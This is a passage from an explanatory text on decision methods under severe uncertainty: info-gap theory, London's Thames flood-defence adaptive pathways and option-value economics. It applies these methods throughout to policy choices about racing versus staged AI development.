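Info-gap theory starts with a best estimate, rather than with a plan as robust decision making does, and is used to measure how wrong that estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory, and researchers have since applied it to water supply, conservation and economic policy. London's water system is a useful test because one team tried both methods on it and at first got different answers.

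### How wrong an estimate can be

The theory grew out of mechanical engineering, and one of its simplest examples is a beam resting on two supports. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, considers a designer who has an estimate of the load on the beam but doesn't know how far the real load might differ from it. The beam fails if the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends it, exceeds a critical value M. For a beam of length L under an even load of w per metre, the bending moment is greatest in the middle, where it equals wL²/8. If the estimated load is w₀, the real load can exceed the estimate by up to

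h = 8M/L² − w₀

before the beam fails. For example, a four-metre beam with a critical value of 3,000 newton-metres and an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre can tolerate an error of 500, or half the estimate.

An info-gap analysis of any other problem has the same parts. Around the best estimate, the analyst draws a family of sets, each containing all the smaller ones. The size of a set, h, is the largest error it allows for, and nobody has to say how large the real error might be. A model gives the result R(q, u) of each option q for each possible truth u, and the decision-maker names a required result, r. The robustness function is the largest error at which the option is still certain to achieve that result:

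robustness of q = the largest h for which R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in the set of size h.

The method recommends the most robust option. It maximises protection against error and only satisfices the result.

Robustness falls as the required result becomes more demanding, and it reaches zero at the result the estimate predicts. In the example, the predicted bending moment is 2,000 newton-metres, so a designer who insisted on staying below that figure would have no room for error. Anyone who picks the option with the best predicted result and counts on getting that result has no room for error either.

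Errors can also be favourable. The opportuneness function is the smallest error that would make a windfall possible, meaning a result far better than the required one:

opportuneness of q = the smallest h for which R(q, u) ≥ the windfall for some u in the set of size h.

Low values are better here because they mean that a little good luck would be enough. This function gives info-gap theory a way to consider the good extreme, whereas maximin takes no account of how good the best outcome is.

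### Racing and staging with an estimated danger of 5%

With the scores used earlier for the two groups of forecasters, racing has an expected score of 100 − 100p, where p is the probability that AI is dangerous. The expected score for staged development is 90 − 40p if developers can stop in time and 90 − 85p if they can't. The table uses a best estimate of 5% for p, which is the median probability of extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It shows how many percentage points too low that estimate can be before each strategy's expected score falls below a required minimum.

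| Required expected score | Racing | Staging, stop works | Staging, stop fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | Any error | 42 |
| 70 | 25 | 45 | 18.5 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 | 6.8 |
| 85 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 5 | Already misses | Already misses |

Racing guarantees a score of 70 only if p is no higher than 30%, while staging with a working stop guarantees it up to 50%. Since p is estimated at 5%, the estimate can be too low by 25 points under racing and by 45 under staging. If the required score is 85, the limits fall to 15% for racing and 12.5% for staging. The margins are then 10 points and 7.5 points, so racing becomes the more robust choice.

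The ranking switches at a required score of 83.3, which is what both strategies score when p is 16.7%. The ranking by expected value also switches at that p. Info-gap theory has therefore replaced the question of whether p is above 16.7% with whether a score of 83.3 is good enough. People who can't agree about p may find it easier to agree on a standard, though probably not one as abstract as this score.

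If the stop fails, racing is more robust at every standard above 33, so the method's result depends as heavily as the others' on whether developers can stop. The guarantee also covers only the expected score, so a strategy can meet the standard and still end in catastrophe.

A lower p could bring only a small windfall, since p can only fall from 5% to zero. A larger windfall would come from a future much better than anyone had estimated. Suppose p stays at 5%, the good future might score more than 100, and staging always keeps nine-tenths of its value. To reach an expected score of 150, the good future would have to be 58% better than estimated under racing and 73% better under staging. Racing is therefore more opportune, but staging with a working stop is more robust at a standard of 70, so the decision-maker still has to choose between them. Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness "antagonistic"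 when one can improve only at the expense of the other, and he expects some conflict of this kind in most design problems.

### The London comparison

Evgenii Matrosov, Ashley Woods and Julien Harou applied info-gap theory and RDM to the same problem in *Robust Decision Making and Info-Gap Decision Theory for water resource system planning* (2013). They compared 20 portfolios of new infrastructure for London's water supply, which comes from the Thames basin. River flows, water demand and energy prices were highly uncertain. They judged the portfolios on several measures, including reliability, the risk of low reservoirs, costs, energy use and the amount of water left in the rivers.

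Both methods used simulations to look for a portfolio that would work acceptably in many futures, but they initially favoured different ones. The info-gap analysis summarised how each portfolio would do under the most dire and the most favourable conditions. RDM sampled a wider mix of futures, including many between these extremes, and then applied scenario discovery.

These differences can change a ranking. Suppose that a portfolio does well in almost every future but fails in one unusual combination of drought and high demand that is fairly close to the estimate. Its info-gap robustness is low, because that is measured by the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. The same failure would barely lower an RDM score that counts successful futures. Matrosov, Woods and Harou concluded that the details of each method can skew the results towards particular plans, and that planners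 understand the results better when they use both. The methods disagreed even about a system that engineers can simulate well, so people planning for AI should not assume that a strategy is best because one method rates it as robust.

Another study of the Thames system, *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013), compared RDM with economic optimisation instead.

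The ranking of options can also reverse in English water planning, as it does between racing and staging. Water companies in England and Wales normally allow for uncertainty by adding a safety margin, called headroom, to their plans. *Using information-gap decision theory for water resources planning under severe uncertainty* (Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan, 2012) found that some options that do worse than others when uncertainty is low do better when it is higher. A company that looked only at the usual margin could miss this reversal.

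A water plan usually has to meet several standards at once. One method Ben-Haim suggests is to rate each option by whichever requirement would fail first. A portfolio that could cope with large errors about costs and demand would still get a low rating if a small error could leave too little water in the river. Planners therefore don't have to put a price on a healthy river, but someone still has to set the minimum standard for it.

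### Climate policy and conservation

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) similarly compared strategies for greenhouse gas emissions. It considered several emissions paths in a world where the climate might cross a dangerous threshold at an unknown point, and where people could learn about the threshold over time. A draft tested four strategies in 2,662 futures, according to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) by Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the most persistent critic of info-gap theory. The model was a version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, in which a major system of Atlantic currents collapses if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level.

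The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues note that the methods order their analyses differently. An info-gap analyst first describes the uncertainty and then calculates how much each option can tolerate, while an RDM analyst ends by describing the futures in which a plan fails.

Info-gap theory also differs from RDM in having separate functions for gains and losses. Regret, which RDM often uses, counts a missed gain and an avoidable loss in the same way. Info-gap analysts can treat a probability itself as the uncertain estimate, as p is for racing and staging, whereas RDM analysts can leave probabilities until the end of the analysis.

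In the draft, Hall and colleagues wrote that neither method strictly ranks the options. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's books tell readers to choose the most robust option. That is correct for any single required result, but Ben-Haim also encourages decision-makers to try different requirements. Each option then has a curve instead of a score, and the curves can cross, so the ranking can depend on the requirement. Sniedovich's stronger objection is that it would have been easy to check all four strategies in all 2,662 futures, so there was little need for a method that works outwards from an estimate.

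Conservation biologists have used info-gap theory widely. When they reconsidered an earlier decision about how to protect the Sumatran rhino, they found that the preferred option could change once they allowed for errors in the probabilities and in the values placed on the outcomes. Other researchers have applied the theory to "innovation dilemmas", in which a new option promises more than an old one but is less well understood. Technion's *Environmental Regulation* lists the control of the light brown apple moth in California as an example, and advanced AI poses a much larger dilemma of the same kind.

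### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, calls info-gap theory "voodoo" decision-making. Supporters of the theory recommend it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and nobody can say that the truth is more likely to be near it than far away. The robustness function measures only how far conditions can move from the estimate before an option first fails, so it gives no information about how the option performs beyond that distance.

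For example, suppose that an unknown quantity could be anything from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 50. One plan works only between 40 and 60, while another works everywhere except between 52 and 53. The first plan tolerates an error of 10 and the second an error of only 2, so info-gap theory ranks the plan that fails across 80% of the range above the one that fails across 1%. Another of Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) describes a theorem showing that, in general, vast regions of possibility may have no effect on the result.

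Sniedovich says info-gap robustness is the same as the "radius of stability", a measure that mathematicians and engineers have used since about 1960 to find how large a disturbance a system can take before it breaks down. He accepts its use for small disturbances around a known value. It suits a beam whose usual load has been measured, but a guess about future technology is a much weaker starting point.

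One advantage of stopping at the first failure is that the robustness function involves no average, so the infinite expected losses that troubled Weitzman can't arise. However, they are avoided only because the function leaves out the tail of the distribution, which is the part that worried him.

Sniedovich's objection has little force in the example of racing and staging. Expected scores fall steadily as p rises, so a strategy that fails at one value of p also fails at every higher value. If the required score is 70 and the stop works, racing passes up to a p of 30% and staging passes up to 50%. Staging is therefore at least as likely to meet the standard, whatever probabilities one gives to the different values of p. The starting estimate doesn't affect this ranking, since staging tolerates 20 points more than racing whether the estimate is 1% or 20%.

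Ben-Haim has presented theorems in which the more robust choice has the better chance of survival. Such results depend on conditions, like the steady fall in this example, that many problems don't meet. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, quoted in Sniedovich's review of his work (2011), doubts whether the approach makes sense for systems such as the climate, where effects are not proportional to causes and the robustness functions can mislead. Plans for AI could present a similar difficulty. A staged plan might work if rivals were far behind, or if they were so close that everyone accepted common rules, but fail if they were in between.

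Sprenger also notes that how distance from the estimate is measured is likely to affect the outcome. Suppose that p and the value of the good future are both uncertain, that staging still keeps nine-tenths of that value, and that the required score is 70. If each percentage point of error in p comes with a 1% shortfall in that value, staging tolerates an error in p of 16 points and racing 14. If it comes with a 3% shortfall, racing tolerates 6.9 points and staging 6.4. Info-gap theory doesn't determine how to compare errors in the two quantities, so the analyst can change the ranking with a choice that few readers would notice.

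Hayes, Barry and colleagues examined the method in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), published in an ecology journal. Keith Hayes had published an info-gap paper with Ben-Haim six years earlier, so not all of the theory's critics had always opposed it. In passages quoted in Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Hayes and colleagues object that users appeal to plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", although this is incompatible with the theory's core premise. They want anyone who uses the method to explain why it should give useful answers in that particular case.

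Hall and a colleague had tried to supply such a reason in a 2009 study of flood risk, which Sniedovich quotes. They assumed that possible values "become increasingly unlikely as they diverge" from the estimate, which would justify paying most attention to values near it. But this assumption is a judgement about probability, much like those hidden in the Bureau of Reclamation's choice of river flows, and Sniedovich points out that it doesn't appear in Ben-Haim's own account of the theory.

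Ben-Haim gives a more modest defence in his lecture notes. He writes that large robustness supports a decision if the sets around the estimate represent realistic variation in the system. This condition is sensible, but a planner needs to know a good deal about the system to check it.

Ben-Haim has also argued, with Barry Schwartz and Cliff Dacso, that trying to maximise utility may be "self-deceptive" when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities (the abstract appears in Sniedovich's 2010 review of the article). This is a good warning against false precision, but it doesn't answer Sniedovich's criticism, because someone with no idea of the probabilities also has no reason to concentrate on the area around one estimate. A better answer is that decision-makers will often act on their best estimate anyway, and it is useful for them to know how large an error they could survive. Info-gap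 analysis is therefore a good way to check a decision but a weaker way to choose one.

### Whether info-gap theory is a form of maximin

Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, and Ben-Haim has long denied it. In Sniedovich's proof, the decision-maker chooses an option and the size of the set of possible values. The choice is allowed only if the option achieves the required result even at the worst value in the set. The decision-maker then looks for the largest allowed size. Mathematically this is a maximin problem, except that it maximises the tolerable error instead of the worst result.

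Ben-Haim usually replies that info-gap analysis doesn't require anybody to know the worst case. Both of them have a point. In the example where a stop works, someone who applies maximin to expected scores and thinks p could be anything up to 15% would race, because racing scores at least 85 and staging at least 84. If they thought p could be as high as 50%, the minimums would be 50 for racing and 70 for staging, so they would develop in stages. A user of maximin therefore has to set the range of p, while a user of info-gap theory has to set the required score. For any range, some required score leads to the same choice.

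The practical difference is whether people can more easily specify a minimum acceptable outcome or the worst plausible conditions. Planners in London can probably say how often they would accept restrictions on water use more easily than they can name the driest possible climate. For AI, a minimum acceptable future may be no easier to specify than a maximum plausible danger.

Some users of the theory accept the connection with maximin. Brendan Wintle and other conservation scientists wrote that info-gap theory "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst outcome at each level of uncertainty, according to Sniedovich's review of their paper (2011).

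The opportuneness function is the reverse of a worst-case rule. Sniedovich describes it as assuming that nature cooperates with the decision-maker, since a single favourable value is enough. A good opportuneness value by itself is therefore weak evidence for an option. It measures how far the truth would have to be from the estimate to produce a utopia, but not how likely that is.

### Choosing an estimate when experts form two groups

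Info-gap theory starts from a single estimate, but the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk gave two, 0.12% from the sceptics and 20% from the concerned group. If the required expected score is 70 and the stop works, staging ranks above racing with either estimate. Racing still meets the requirement if the sceptics' estimate is too low by up to 30 percentage points, or the concerned group's by up to 10. For staging, those margins are 50 and 30 percentage points.

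Suppose the required score is 85. The sceptics' estimate could be off by about 15 points before racing missed that standard, and by about 12 before staging did, so the sceptics would race. At the concerned group's estimate of 20%, both strategies already miss the standard, so that group would have to lower it or look for a better plan.

Averaging the estimates can make info-gap theory favour the worse plan. The two groups' median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 and 2045, with a midpoint of about 2247. A plan that worked only if this happened between 2160 and 2335 would tolerate an error of almost 90 years from the midpoint, yet it would fail if either forecast were right. A plan that worked within 50 years of either forecast, but not in between, would have no robustness because it would fail at the midpoint. Hall's assumption that values become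 less likely further from the estimate is wrong in a case like this, because the most likely values lie far from the midpoint on both sides.

One remedy is to run the analysis separately for each group's estimate and look for a plan that is robust in both. Staging is robust in both at a standard of 70. If the two analyses favour different plans, however, someone has to decide how much weight each group deserves.

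The starting estimate can also be a whole probability distribution, just as the estimated load on Ben-Haim's beam can vary along its length. An analyst could start with even odds that each group is right and calculate how far the odds can shift before a strategy fails the standard. At a standard of 85, racing passes until the concerned group's weight rises from 50% to 75%, and staging passes until it reaches 62%. This approach keeps both peaks in the analysis, but it assumes that one of the two groups is exactly right, and the even odds are a guess.

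None of this helps if the requirement applies to the actual outcome. Suppose a government wants a score of at least 50 whatever happens. The unknown is then whether AI is safe or dangerous, and no sequence of intermediate cases connects the two. The size of the set is therefore no longer meaningful, and the government only has to decide whether to include dangerous AI in it.

Info-gap theory is easier to apply to narrower quantities within a staged plan, such as the leading developer's lead over its rivals, which people can estimate from the dates on which companies release similar systems. An analyst could calculate how far the actual lead could fall short of the estimate before the developer would lack time to complete a planned safety pause. If that margin were only a few weeks, the developer would know that the plan needed an agreement with its rivals.

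## The Thames Estuary and adaptive pathways

A plan that can change depends less on its first estimate. For example, regular checks on supply and demand removed most of the failures in the Inland Empire water agency's plan. Researchers in the Netherlands and flood planners in London developed ways to design a whole plan around such checks, and London has used its plan since 2012.

### Building a pathway

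*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) starts by finding the tipping point of each possible action, the conditions under which the action no longer meets the plan's objectives. For a sea wall, the tipping point might be a rise in sea level of half a metre. The wall would reach it in 100 years if the sea rose by 5 mm a year and in 50 years if it rose by 10 mm. Planners simulate many futures to see how much this date could vary, but they need only a rough answer, such as "in about 50 years, and not before 40".

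They then map which actions can follow which, in a diagram like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can change to another line. Every route meets the same minimum standard, so the method is a form of satisficing. Planners compare the routes' costs and side effects on a separate scorecard.

In one of the paper's examples, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would each work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would need replacing after about five years. Action C would last the century in every scenario but one, in which planners would have to switch to A, B or D. If C is much cheaper than A and D, it may be sensible to choose it and watch for signs of the scenario in which it would fail.

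Planners choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger for each, the value at which the plan changes. They also decide in advance what each trigger will set off, from a small correction to a complete reassessment. Some triggers let planners take advantage of good news. A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to build. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames, finds the latest safe moment to decide by starting from the date when the new defence must be ready and subtracting the time needed for planning and construction.

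### London's plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes it when a storm surge or a very high tide could overtop the river walls upstream. Downstream, higher walls and embankments hold back the storm tides on their own.

According to the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the sea in the estuary would probably rise by 20 to 90 cm over the next century, or by up to 2 m in the very unlikely event of extreme polar melting. The agency based its dates on a rise of 90 cm by 2100. It also tested its options against a 2.7 m increase in the highest water levels, including storm surges. An earlier worst case was 4.2 m, and lowering it to 2.7 m allowed the agency to drop the idea of a permanent barrage across the estuary this century.

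The agency kept four options open rather than immediately building defences for the worst case, which it decided would be expensive and environmentally damaging, and might produce a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly. London could improve the existing Barrier, create marshes to store floodwater, build a new barrier further downstream, or build one with locks, which could close on ordinary high tides and still let ships through. All four begin with maintaining and raising the existing defences, so the agency could start work without choosing between them.

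The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the conditions that set the main deadlines. Two of these conditions concern the water level that has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

| Step | Condition it must come before | Date in 2012 plan | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | One-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
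| Raise upstream defences | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's future | Enough time left to build | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | One-in-1,000 level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of Barrier closures, new building on the floodplain and public attitudes to flood risk. It reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten, or sooner if an indicator changes sharply.

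### What the reviews changed

*Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021) reports the monitoring results that began the first full review. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency adopted the highest of the UK's official 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. It also raised its estimate of present-day high tides. Both changes meant that the Barrier would reach 50 closures a year sooner. The agency later moved the first deadline for raising the upstream defences 15 years earlier.

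The Barrier's deadline stayed at 2070 because the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had anticipated, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing a replacement from 2050 to 2040, to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. The agency had underestimated how long preparation would take, so London lost ten years in which to learn more about the climate before choosing.

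It made a similar correction downstream, where it now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the work instead of five. Planning for defences that must be ready by 2040 therefore has to start between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035.

The review also reopened the choice between options. In 2012 the agency favoured two, improving the existing Barrier and building a new one at Long Reach. Their costs and benefits are now so close to those of the alternatives that the agency has kept every option open and will reassess them all by 2030. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, counting different sites separately. The agency can't yet justify the cost of a barrier with locks, but expects London to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

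### How early London has to decide

The agency's current dates allow 30 years to prepare and build the chosen option:

latest decision date = 2070 − 30 = 2040.

If London chose its new defences at the end of 2026 and the work took the full 30 years, they would be ready at the end of 2056. The plan can therefore cope if the existing Barrier falls below its required standard up to 13 years early. If that happened in 2050, London would have needed to decide in 2020. That early a date is plausible. E-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes an outside observer who was "fairly confident" that the Barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the agency used it less, forecast tides better and raised London's walls. The agency replies that it already plans for a high rate of sea-level rise.

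A government in a hurry could probably build faster than this. Missing the deadline would raise London's yearly chance of flooding above one in 1,000, and the chance would keep growing until the new defences were finished.

The same calculation can give a trigger in metres, so that the decision date would move automatically if the sea rose faster or slower. The sea rose about 10 cm between 1990 and 2018, so reaching 1.15 m by 2100 would require an average rise of 12.8 mm a year after 2018. The table assumes that storm tides rise as fast as the average sea level.

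| Rate of sea-level rise | Rise in 30 years | Level at the Barrier at which London must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mm a year, as measured since 1990 | 11 cm | 6.39 m |
| 12.8 mm a year, to match the projection | 38 cm | 6.12 m |
| 20 mm a year, the extreme case of 2 m in a century | 60 cm | 5.90 m |

The tipping point is 6.5 m in every row, but the trigger varies by half a metre. So an adaptive plan still needs a forecast, but only for the 30 years it takes to build the next defence rather than for the whole century. A shorter lead time would make the forecast less important. With the 20-year lead time allowed in 2012, the trigger in the middle row would have been 6.24 m.

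### Signals that arrive late

Barrier closures show how hard it can be to interpret a signpost. The Barrier began operating in 1982 and had closed almost 200 times by early 2021, or about five times a year. But 50 of those closures came between mid-2013 and mid-2014, and most years had five or fewer. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in closures.

Planners can smooth out such swings by averaging, but this delays the signal. If closures jumped from five a year to 60 and stayed there, a ten-year average would take nine years to pass 50. Acting on a single year's count would be faster, but the agency would then have hit its limit in 2014 because of one unusual winter.

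The agency instead projects future closures from a steadier signpost, the height of ordinary spring tides, which rises with sea level and varies much less than the weather. This works well when scientists understand what drives the danger. But it means the agency brought the upstream deadline forward largely because of a new projection and a better estimate of today's tides, long before closures had visibly increased. The original Dutch researchers wanted plans that depended less on any particular set of climate scenarios. London's plan does, since a new scenario changes the dates but not the heights of the walls, though the agency still can't wait for the trend to appear in the closure record.

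### The cost of keeping options open

An early choice can rule out later ones. If developers build on the only suitable site for a new barrier, a barrier can no longer be built, however much the sea rises. The agency has identified 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach where a barrier might go, and it wants to secure the land it needs by 2050. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to land for all of them, and demand for land in the estuary is very high.

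Flexible structures also cost more at first. For example, a wall needs stronger foundations if engineers may later raise it. The agency expects to save money over the structure's life, but only if someone eventually uses the extra strength.

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan at £16.2 billion for 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than it estimated in 2012. This isn't a measure of what flexibility costs, since the agency blames inflation, walls that are deteriorating faster than expected and a better understanding of the defences. But repairing old defences while waiting is part of the price of delay, and that part has turned out higher than planned. (Economists have formal ways of comparing this price with the value of waiting for better information.)

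London lost unusually little by waiting because the existing Barrier would protect the city for decades more, and raising the walls was worthwhile under every pathway. A city whose defences were already failing would have gained less from delaying the choice.

### Whether governments keep to their plans

People can renegotiate a trigger when they reach it. The limit of 50 closures a year is the agency's judgement of how often it can use the Barrier and still maintain it. To stay below the limit, the agency intends to stop using the Barrier against river floods in west London by 2035 and to forecast every high tide to within 20 cm by 2040. These are real improvements, but a future government short of money could also decide that the Barrier can manage 60 closures. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the government had new engineering evidence or was making an excuse.

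One protection is to keep some parts of the plan fixed. The agency says the required heights of the defences won't change, even if the dates do. A second is to arrange funding and legal powers in advance, but London is weaker in this respect. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that it is unclear how the government will fund the plan. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length, and outside London it has no express power to make other owners do repairs. In 2021, 97.5% of the defences met their target condition, below the agency's goal of 98% and down from 98.6% five years earlier.

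The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water in the Netherlands, has stronger support. It has long-term funding and a basis in law, and the government plans to evaluate its progress every six years (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*). These arrangements make it harder for a new government to neglect the plan, but they don't guarantee that the government will take an expensive or unpopular step when a signal arrives. The programme's pathway maps also group many measures into short, medium and long term instead of tying each one to an exact threshold, which makes the triggers easier to agree on but also easier to ignore.

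Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers on adaptive pathways and concluded that few pathways have been fully carried out, though the Delta Programme may be an exception. They blame planning rules designed for fixed plans, officials who don't want to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits combined with short political cycles. In the United States, the law allows agencies to make adaptive water plans, but courts have rejected some for not specifying how the agencies would meet their legal duties.

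Citizens may also doubt that a future government will act. When planners on the Hutt River in New Zealand proposed a sequence of flood measures, residents asked for the most drastic one straight away, which was to move people out and make room for the river. The money was available then and might not have been later, and residents thought it unfair to leave the affected households uncertain about their future. Their choice was reasonable, because keeping an option open is worth little if nobody will fund it later.

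### How good the evidence is

Officials have so far carried out the reviews in London's plan and changed dates when the evidence changed. It will be harder to commit billions of pounds to a particular barrier on time. London may not face that decision until 2040, although the agency has said it could come sooner.

There is less evidence from elsewhere. Only 18 of the papers in the 2024 review identified indicators to monitor, and 13 defined trigger values. Another study cited there found some evidence of pathway-style planning in eight of 61 coastal regions. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), which looks back on ten years of the method in New Zealand, describes early, concrete action on climate change as "elusive". Haasnoot and colleagues are more positive about the method's effects on planners. They report that planners often discovered they had more options than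 they had thought. Two of the four reviewers helped invent the method, and the reviewers relied partly on their own experience, so this is weaker evidence than an independent evaluation.

It is hard to prove that adaptive planning works. In 1993 James Dewar and colleagues pointed out that following a single plan over time can't show that a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. London can't test two plans side by side. The 2013 paper responds that simulations, theory and experience can all provide some evidence. Simulations can show that an adaptive plan does better if people follow it, but they can't easily show whether people will follow it.

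### When adaptive plans work

London's experience suggests three conditions. The danger has to grow slowly enough, and in a way people can measure. A clear warning has to come before serious harm. And people have to be able to complete the next action in the time between the warning and the harm, which means that

warning time > time to confirm the signal + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out.

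The estuary meets these conditions fairly well. The sea rises by millimetres a year, tide gauges measure it, and the agency has decades to respond. However, the review that moved the Barrier decision to 2040 showed how easily planners can underestimate the time they need to respond. The time available could also shrink if the Antarctic ice sheet began to collapse quickly.

The third condition is much harder to meet when a danger grows exponentially. If the danger doubles every six months and a response takes two years, it will grow 16-fold before the response is ready. The trigger then has to be set at a sixteenth of the highest tolerable level, when many people will still see no reason to act.

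A sudden catastrophe does not meet the first two conditions, because it has no gradual trend to measure and gives no warning before the harm. It usually does not meet the third either, unless the response is already in place. Storm surges are also sudden, but the Thames Barrier can protect London from them because it is in place before the storm forms. The city began planning a barrier after the North Sea flood of 1953 and had one in operation 29 years later. Adaptive planning can help people decide when to build a standing defence, but only if they have some warning that they will need it.

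An adaptive plan can prevent a permanent disaster if the warning comes early enough, so irreversibility doesn't break any of the three conditions by itself. But it does remove the chance to recover from a missed signal. A new barrier finished five years late would still protect London for most of a century, and people built the first one because of what they learned from the flood of 1953, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

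The smaller AI disasters that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects could act as triggers, but only if governments had time to respond before a larger one happened.

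## Economic models of regulating a technology of unknown danger

London can put off choosing its next flood barrier because the present one still works and planners will know more about sea levels by 2040. Economists have studied this kind of delay since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry showed that people should be slower to take a step they can't undo if they expect to learn more about its effects. More recent models apply this idea to AI.

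### The value of waiting

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide later. The farmland would be worth 60 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 40 in the first period. In the second, it has a 40% chance of being worth 150, perhaps because its plants yield a medicine, and a 60% chance of being worth 10. Clearing it now is worth 120, and keeping it forever is worth 40 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 106, so the usual comparison favours clearing.

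But if the government will find out the forest's value before the second period, it can wait, then keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one. That plan is worth

40 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 136.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) points out that it can be best to postpone a project even when its expected net value is positive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes the value of waiting as a "shadow tax" on the irreversible step. Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for a farm, which can't be undone. Clearing now gains 20 in the first period, but there is a 40% chance that the forest will turn out to be worth 90 more than the farm, so the expected regret is 36 (0.4 × 90). The government should wait, even if it is not risk-averse, because the immediate gain is less than 36.

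In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile mainly because research makes AI safer. In these economic models, the danger stays the same, and the only benefit of waiting is finding out how large it is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better science. The deaths that Bostrom counts during a pause are a similar loss.

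The result is well established for all-or-nothing choices like this one. But economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning always favours a smaller first step when people can choose its size. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

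### Holding back the most dangerous uses

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, in which case every sector using it does harm and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain is greater than

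(chance of a disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (lasting loss if stuck).

The least harmful sectors pass this test first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as a disaster comes to seem unlikely.

In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The chance of a disaster has fallen to about 3% if none has happened by then. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and partly because its future benefits are so large that a short delay loses only a small share of them. Their equations imply that the first sectors should nevertheless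 adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years rather than about 18.

These dates are a poor guide to AI. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting at first, and that it improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it doesn't cover the 10% growth that Jones considers. Most importantly, it assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a full rollout, but they accept that early use might speed up learning. In that case, it would be worth trying the technology early in sectors that could easily switch back.

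The order of adoption depends less on these assumptions. Companies bear only part of the harm, so they adopt the technology too early and may begin with the most harmful uses. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Taxing each sector separately could correct this, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the harm in every sector. A single tax rate delays adoption without changing its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest banning the most harmful uses until the risk is lower, possibly alongside a tax. In their model, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation.

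### A limit that moves with the evidence

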